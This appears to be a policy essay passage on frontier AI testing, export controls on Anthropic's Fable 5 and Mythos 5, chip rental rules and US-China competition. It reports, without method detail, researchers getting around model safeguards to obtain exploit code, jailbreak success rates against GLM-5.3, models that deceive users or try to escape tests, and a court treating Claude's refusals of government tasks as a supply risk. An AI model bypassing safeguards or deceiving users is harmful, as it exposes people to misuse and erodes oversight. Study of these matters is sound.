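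On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), under a statute that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped tasks for government users more than once. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

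Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly does not pose this kind of risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage, which usually involves concealment, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

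On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

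The limits in this dispute came from a supplier's contract, so the case does not directly show how the Pentagon would respond to a safety test. But the Pentagon was already using Anthropic's product and valued it, and Hegseth himself praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". It still chose to lose the supplier rather than accept two limits on its own conduct. A foreign government asking for a say over American military models would usually have less to bargain with than Anthropic did.

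NSPM-11 has since turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all the security agencies. They must ensure that no company can disable, block the use of or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Many people see that rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. HSF Kramer reported in the summer that the administration had also proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over every AI tool the government buys.

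This policy removes a protection that ordinary customers have. A developer can switch off its public service if a closed model proves dangerous, but the military's copy would keep running until the military decided to stop using it.

### Companies that answer to a government

A private company can want to sell abroad while its government wants to keep the company's models secret. In China the state sometimes has a formal stake in such companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing and gained a seat on its board. A holding that small does not make a company part of the state under American immunity law, so the United States can sue it or exclude its products like those of any other foreign business. However, the company's own government may stop it from taking a test that it would otherwise take to keep its customers.

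The American restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a similar effect. Earlier that month, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The restrictions also affected foreign AI safety institutes, whose job is to test such models. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but during that time Anthropic could not have complied with a foreign rule requiring tests of those models.

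Beijing could do the same to a Chinese developer, and several laws would help it.

- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Fines run up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and the authorities can revoke a company's business licence.
- Export rules require a licence to transfer certain technologies abroad. China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. It could add the weights of frontier models in the same way.
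- The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, protects documents and data that bear on national security. Officials could apply that description to a frontier developer's technical records.
- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. A test required only of Chinese models would be more vulnerable to this law than one required of every developer.

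How much these laws restrict testing depends on what the test requires. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched it as an online service, so Moonshot did not have to hand over the weights. A stricter test might require unreleased weights, a version without safeguards, or internal records, and Beijing would have much stronger grounds for blocking access to those. It is less clear whether CAISI, which tests models but does not prosecute anyone, would count as a law enforcement body under the Data Security Law. A private auditor probably would not, but the export rules could still apply to it.

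An older dispute about company accounts gives some idea of how Beijing might use these powers. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from checking the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to remove such companies from American exchanges after three years without inspections. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong that autumn and reported in December that they had received complete access.

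The threat of exclusion changed a government's position because China wanted its companies to keep raising money in New York. It worked less well on companies close to the state. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A testing rule might divide Chinese AI developers in a similar way. Those that need foreign customers might get Beijing's permission to take part, while those that do military work stay out. Beijing might instead consider frontier models more sensitive than company accounts and refuse permission to everyone.

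A Chinese company acting on Beijing's orders might escape an American fine, but that would not give it the right to sell an untested model in the United States. In a lawsuit over vitamin C, Chinese exporters argued that their government had required them to fix prices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American courts must consider a foreign government's account of its own law respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of deference to China's interests.

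### Testing the companies that supply governments

Governments buy much of their AI from commercial developers, so a test of those developers could also affect the AI that armies use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes these companies built became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology, but allows them to develop their own where a commercial product would not suit their security or mission needs.

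This dependence can continue through a political dispute, because an agency that wants the best available model may have few suppliers to choose from. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA to use Mythos in cyber operations while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply-chain risk.

Testing a commercial developer's models helps most with faults that armies also want to avoid. If a test shows that a model deceives its users or tries to escape its test environment, and the developer corrects this with further training, a military version built on the corrected model would probably benefit too. The armed forces would have little reason to undo the change, since NSPM-11 requires their systems to be reliable and controllable. Rules that make developers protect their model weights from theft would also help, because a stolen model could end up with a foreign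 army.

The military can ask for a version of a model without safeguards against misuse. The Pentagon now offers its staff two tailored products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" in contract papers that the Pentagon released. Both parties deny agreeing to it, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause in a draft, although Biddle had requested only final documents. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. Testing the public ChatGPT would reveal little about how such a version responds to dangerous requests.

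Lawmakers could also try to write a testing law that covers military versions. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment seems broad enough to include a sale to the Pentagon. But because the bill excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk, the assessment could leave out what the Pentagon intended to do with the model.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, defends release tests by noting that security agencies can get models through private partnerships before the public release, so a test would not hold back the armed forces. This is a good answer to people who fear that testing would make the United States lose its military lead, but it also means that the test would do little to restrain the armed forces.

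Indirect pressure is weaker still across borders. An American test can affect the Chinese army only through a model that a Chinese company also wants to sell in America, and the company could give the army a separate version. Armies can also use models that nobody agreed to sell them. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against them. A release test would have kept the model from them only if it had led Meta to withhold the weights, and the model would probably have passed.

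At home, an army depends more on the AI industry than on any one company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon could replace a developer that set its own limits, but avoiding a legal test that applied to every American developer would be much harder. Congress would have to pass a law to create that test, and it could exempt the armed forces in the same bill.

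## Withholding models and chips from other countries

Even an army that never sells an AI model needs computers to train one. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that frontier developers want, and the United States claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States can therefore hurt a foreign AI programme by withholding chips.

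The threat to withhold chips affects several kinds of developer that a condition on sales does not. A self-funded laboratory, a state-owned company and a military programme all need large numbers of chips to train a frontier model, whether or not they sell it. However, a criminal who runs a small downloaded model needs very few chips.

However, a government can decide who in its country goes short of chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek capped daily use and cut off long conversations for non-paying users to save scarce computing power. A state with too few chips would probably favour its military much as DeepSeek favoured paying users, so chip controls may slow a country's AI companies long before they slow its military.

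### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

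Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told the government. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received an order at 5:21 p.m. to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for any such use and gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply.

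Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later reported that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could also get from a Chinese company. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

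On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

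When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The controls thus helped secure more pre-release testing, but from an American company that was already cooperating. The US government asked nothing of the governments whose citizens lost access, so it is still unclear whether a foreign state would accept tests to regain access to a model.

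The order also interrupted testing by an ally. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China. These letters usually concern particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered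 every foreign national.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain his authority. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. In their letter, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026), the members asked whether Lutnick's department had relied on a section of its regulations that covers military-intelligence uses. Probably few of Fable 5's users had any connection to foreign military intelligence.

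It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens inside the United States. An engineer who shows a foreign colleague a secret design has released it, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights.

To get around this problem, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop an item that the regulations already cover. This theory is unlikely to rescue the order, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The letter restricted the models without specifying which controlled items their answers might help to develop. It also restricted answers that the models had not yet generated, and the department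 has said that potential access alone is not a release.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its product depends on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. The company argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained". A week later the government lifted the controls, which probably left the court with little to decide.

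Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer thinks the company's experience shows that negotiation may be quicker than litigation. Negotiating was sensible for a company losing sales every day, but the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same unanswered questions. Five months later the Commerce Department formally removed an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created, so the department may again have to rely on a private letter if it wants to withhold a model.

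### Chips as a limit on development

The legal basis for chip controls is firmer, because a chip is a physical product that crosses a border. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain performance limits, and the bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

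Chip controls affect a developer much earlier than a release test does. With fewer chips, a developer trains smaller models, trains more slowly, or has less computing power left to serve customers. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing power.

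US export policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range chip. The default had been to refuse licences to send the H200 to China, but officials would now consider each application on its merits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

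Meanwhile, Chinese companies were using chips outside China, sometimes by buying them through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without a licence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the bureau issued guidance on May 31, 2026 that such purchases had required a licence since 2023, wherever the subsidiary was.

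The other route was to rent the chips. A data centre in Malaysia could import them legally and sell their computing power over the internet to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory could then train its model almost as if it owned the chips, without bringing any of them into China.

### The November rule on rented chips

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts renting out access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also covers data centres that already have the chips and later take on such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February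 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

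A small laboratory could manage with 760 H100s, but a frontier one would need far more. At 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a reasonable rate for training, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A company might try to rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites, but the rule combines data centres that share work over a network, and training one large model requires chips that work closely together.

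The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file reports. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Inspectors may have trouble policing this exemption, because companies could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a model at night.

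Enforcement depends heavily on other governments. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. Malaysia already plans to alert its data centres about companies on American blacklists.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With one release a year instead of two, its newest model would be six months old on average rather than three. Even if every new model were as close to the frontier as the last, Moonshot would on average fall about three months further behind.

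This forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen if the department grants some licences. Factors other than chip controls are also slowing Chinese laboratories. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. The Business Times reports that the model was delayed partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

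Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can partly make up for a shortage of chips because the model learns faster. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Chip controls are therefore likely to work better if American developers also protect their models' outputs. Better engineering can also help make up for the shortage. Zhipu says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in November, matches models three or four times its size.

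### Trading chips for tests

A government could use the same controls to bargain by offering chips to countries whose developers accept testing, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed in 2025. Amodei's coalition of democracies would deny chips to adversaries, so China would have little to gain by accepting tests.

Export licences already carry conditions that a deal could build on. Under the January rule, an exporter sending chips to China must show that the buyer will screen its customers. The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The laboratory examines only the chips, but the bureau could add a condition that developers submit any sufficiently large model trained on them for testing before release.

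Such a condition would be hard to enforce once the chips were in China. American officials would need to know which chips had trained which model. If a developer broke its promise, they could only refuse the next shipment, because they could not repossess the chips.

Rented computing power would suit this kind of bargain better. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can see who its customers are and cut one off the same day. The November rule could help if the department granted licences to data centres whose Chinese customers accepted tests. If the department refuses nearly every licence, it will give up the form of supply that is easiest to withdraw.

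Both governments would have to make concessions. The United States would have to supply computing power that it would rather keep from China, and continue to do so as long as developers met the conditions. This promise would be hard to believe, since US policy on chips for China loosened in January and tightened in November. China would have to let outsiders examine its best models, perhaps before release and without their safeguards. It would also have to accept that its laboratories depended on a rival's goodwill.

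The United States and China have bargained over export controls before. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year its Affiliates Rule, which extended trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). That deal was simpler than one about testing would be, because neither side had to admit inspectors or reveal secrets. It also showed that China has supplies it can withhold.

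An American offer of chips becomes less valuable to China as China makes more of its own. Suppose Chinese laboratories want 100 units of computing power, each worth $50 million to them, and accepting tests would cost Beijing the equivalent of $1.5 billion in lost secrecy and independence. If Chinese factories supply 40 units, the United States can offer the other 60, worth $3 billion, and Beijing accepts. If domestic supply rises to 80 units, the American offer is worth only $1 billion and Beijing refuses. Beijing breaks even when domestic supply is 70 units, because the remaining 30 are worth $1.5 billion.

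American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that point. The November rule also tightened checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Beijing is trying to hasten it. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A government that turns down chips to help its own manufacturers has decided that independence is worth a temporary shortage, and would probably want a great deal in return for accepting foreign tests.

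### The search for independent AI

The June order worried America's allies more than its rivals, since Anthropic already did not sell its models in China. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. According to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), some diplomats were already frustrated that Anthropic had at first limited early access to Mythos to American organisations.

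Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for local suppliers, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry expects the Anthropic order to cause similar distrust, because it also distinguished between Americans and foreigners and treated allies like adversaries.

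Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these projects must have started before the June order, so it cannot explain them all. But the order gave their supporters a strong example, because a European hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it within hours after a decision in Washington about a flaw that Amazon had found.

A country that trains its own model is still not fully independent, because it will usually need American-designed chips, which the United States can also withhold. Kerry cites a report he co-wrote, which found that no country, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone. A government that wants protection from another June order might do better to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model on its own servers, even if the backup is less capable.

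For now, Asian data centres have lost some business because of the November rule. The Business Times reports that they are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule may have contributed, although AI-related shares were also falling that month.

### Whether denial preserves a lead

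Supporters of export controls can point to the delays at Moonshot and Zhipu. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. Opponents argue that withholding models and chips gives other countries a reason to build their own instead of buying them, and that once they do, the United States has less to withhold.

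American export controls on chips probably slow China's AI laboratories now, because China can't quickly replace the best American chips. But the controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The United States gains time but will face a stronger competitor later, and nobody can say with much confidence when.

That case is harder to make for withholding models. Foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to other American models, or to Chinese ones, within minutes, and the order did not slow the laboratories building the next Chinese model. A longer or broader ban would have driven more customers away from American companies and given Chinese developers a chance to win them.

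A lead is also more valuable if a country uses the time it provides. In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By September, Zhipu's newest open-weight model roughly matched that early version of Mythos at building exploits, so the defenders had about five months.

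## Whether testing at home is worthwhile when rivals abroad are not tested

A testing rule in one country binds only the developers that country can reach, and some opponents think this makes the rule worse than useless. They argue that an American review would slow American companies but not Chinese laboratories, and that the danger would remain because criminals could use the Chinese models. They add that China might also take the lead in AI, leaving the United States with less say over how anyone builds the technology, including how safely.

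McBride and Thierer (2025) use this argument against international agreements in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They expect authoritarian states to stay out or cheat, and other nations to catch up or race ahead if the United States accepts new limits on its AI industry. The objection applies even more strongly to a purely national rule than to a treaty, because rivals have not promised to follow it.

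President Trump takes a similar view. In September 2026 he played down the need to check AI development and said he did not want to cede America's edge to China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were then calling for a coordinated slowdown, Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. By asking for coordination, they accepted part of the objection, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

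The objection has already affected policy. The 30-day review in Trump's June order is voluntary. An earlier draft reportedly made it mandatory and longer, until industry leaders raised concerns, according to Steptoe's *President Trump issues executive order on advanced AI review*.

### What the tests cost

The tests themselves are cheap compared with training a frontier model. In 2024 Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model.

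Scott Alexander made a more generous estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025. He guessed that two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would cost about one three-thousandth to one thousandth as much as training.

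The result depends heavily on the forecast of training costs. If a model cost only $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing would add 2.5 percent. People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from staff time, complexity and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1 percent of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for stricter rules later, such as outside audits.

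Alexander then compared this cost with America's advantage in computing power, which chip controls help to maintain. He estimated that America has ten times China's computing power, and calculated that a 2 percent cost would reduce this to about 9.8 times. He also thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years of progress. If equal ratios of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a 2 percent cost would set American developers back by about three to six days.

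A 30-day wait is much longer than that. Alexander was writing about laws like California's, which require developers to run tests and disclose the results but not to wait for a government reviewer. His estimate is good evidence that the expense of testing would not make the United States lose its lead. It is little help in judging a mandatory review, where the delay matters more than the money.

Regulation could even help the United States stay ahead in some ways. Alexander points out that California's law makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Wilson expected testing to make businesses more willing to adopt AI, as safety checks do for aircraft and food, but she relied mainly on surveys about trust, which are weak evidence of what businesses will buy.

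### How much of the lead a review would use up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead of closed models by finding the first publicly available one to match an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which used a different index, found that open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May.

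The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

If a review delays every American release and no Chinese one, the simplest estimate subtracts the length of the review from the lead.

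| Length of review | General lead left | Cyber lead left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 93 days | about 200 days |
| 30 days | 63 days | about 170 days |
| 60 days | 33 days | about 140 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | about 110 days |

A 30-day review would use up about a third of the general lead and 15 percent of the cyber lead. A 90-day review would use up nearly all of the general lead.

The lead over China may be smaller than these figures, because Chinese developers sometimes sell a model before they publish its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale as an online service on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before its weights came out. The sale date was 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. If a review had delayed Fable 5.1 by 30 days, American customers would have had it for 22 days before they could buy a Chinese equivalent.

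Public benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

The subtraction also counts a delay in release as a delay in development. While the government reviews a finished model, the developer can use it internally and train the next one, and the security agencies may already have it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A release review leaves that private lead mostly intact but shortens the time the public has access to an American model that is better than any Chinese one.

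Delays do not add up from one model to the next. If every release comes 30 days late while development continues on schedule, the tenth model will be 30 days late, just like the first.

Part of the wait may overlap with precautions developers already take. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to partners 13 days before the public release in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Under the June order, the government's 30 days come before partners get access, but a law could let the two periods run at the same time. Delay may also slow some rivals, because a laboratory that wants to train its model on an American model's answers usually has to wait until that model is available.

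Still, public use matters to the competition. Alexander himself thinks China's most likely way to win is by using AI in factories, drones and public services sooner than the United States does. A late release would slow American businesses somewhat, though many probably take longer than a month to adopt a new model anyway.

### How much harm a partial rule can prevent

A rule can reduce harm even if no foreign laboratory obeys it. Suppose the models of tested developers account for a share q of the harm people expect from AI, and testing removes a fraction e of that share. Total harm then falls by

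q × e

In a hypothetical example, tested developers account for 70 percent of expected harm (q = 0.7) and testing removes half of that share (e = 0.5). Total harm falls by 35 percent, and the 30 percent from untested models does not change.

As untested models improve and gain users, q falls. People whom a tested model refuses to help can also switch to an untested one. If a fraction s of the harm that testing would have prevented still happens because of this switching, testing reduces harm by only q × e × (1 − s). The figures below are also invented.

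| Position of untested models | q | e | s | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 35% |
| Closer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Nearly level | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |

For hackers, switching is already fairly easy. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, Zhipu's earlier model, and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which got about as far. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A criminal who needs only the abilities of a six-month-old model therefore loses little when an American company turns him away.

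If a test leads a company to correct a model that deceives its users or ignores their instructions, the correction prevents accidents that a Chinese model would not cause instead. The objection that rivals abroad are not tested is therefore much stronger against tests for misuse than against tests for loss of control.

The value of e is harder to judge. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never got around those of the Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the size of the difference suggests that safeguards can be very effective. However, Anthropic built its safeguards without a testing law. The value of e should include only the improvements a law would add, which may be small for a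 careful company and large for a careless one.

Testing could also increase the harm from untested models if customers switched to them rather than wait for American ones. In the first row of the table, that harm would have to more than double to cancel the benefit of testing, while in the last row a rise of about 9 percent would be enough. A lawmaker therefore needs to know roughly how many users a review would drive away, which nobody has measured.

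None of this shows how much the lead matters. Someone who believes that Chinese leadership in AI would be a disaster in itself might reject even a 35 percent fall in harm if it made that outcome noticeably more likely, while someone who thinks accidents and misuse are the larger danger would accept the same trade. Much of McBride and Thierer's disagreement with supporters of testing is over this judgement, which cannot be settled by measuring the lead.

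### Warning time for defenders

A test can also help against models that nobody tests. If testers find a dangerous capability in the leading American model, untested models will probably have it a few months later. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders.

Defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. On updated systems, users of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, could no longer exploit the flaws that the defenders had fixed by then.

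Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, but another company might have released the same model at once. In that case, a mandatory test would give the government at least some warning. Defenders can also use the 30 days of a review to prepare if the testers share what they find, so that time need not be lost, contrary to the objection.

Warning is less useful when fixes take a long time to reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers before users are protected. Defenders need enough time to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed.

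The value of the head start over GLM-5.3 is also disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. The quiet month he cited is consistent with his view, but also with defenders having used their time well.

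A few months' warning would probably help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while a government needs much longer to develop a vaccine or stockpile protective equipment. Even in cybersecurity, the warning time has been getting shorter. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026.

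### When the objection succeeds

The objection holds for a long review. If the government had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have gone on sale 38 days before it. American businesses would have had good reason to try the Chinese model, and some might have stayed with it. A law could let a developer release its model after 30 days unless testers had found a specific danger, so that a shortage of testers would not turn a short review into a long one.

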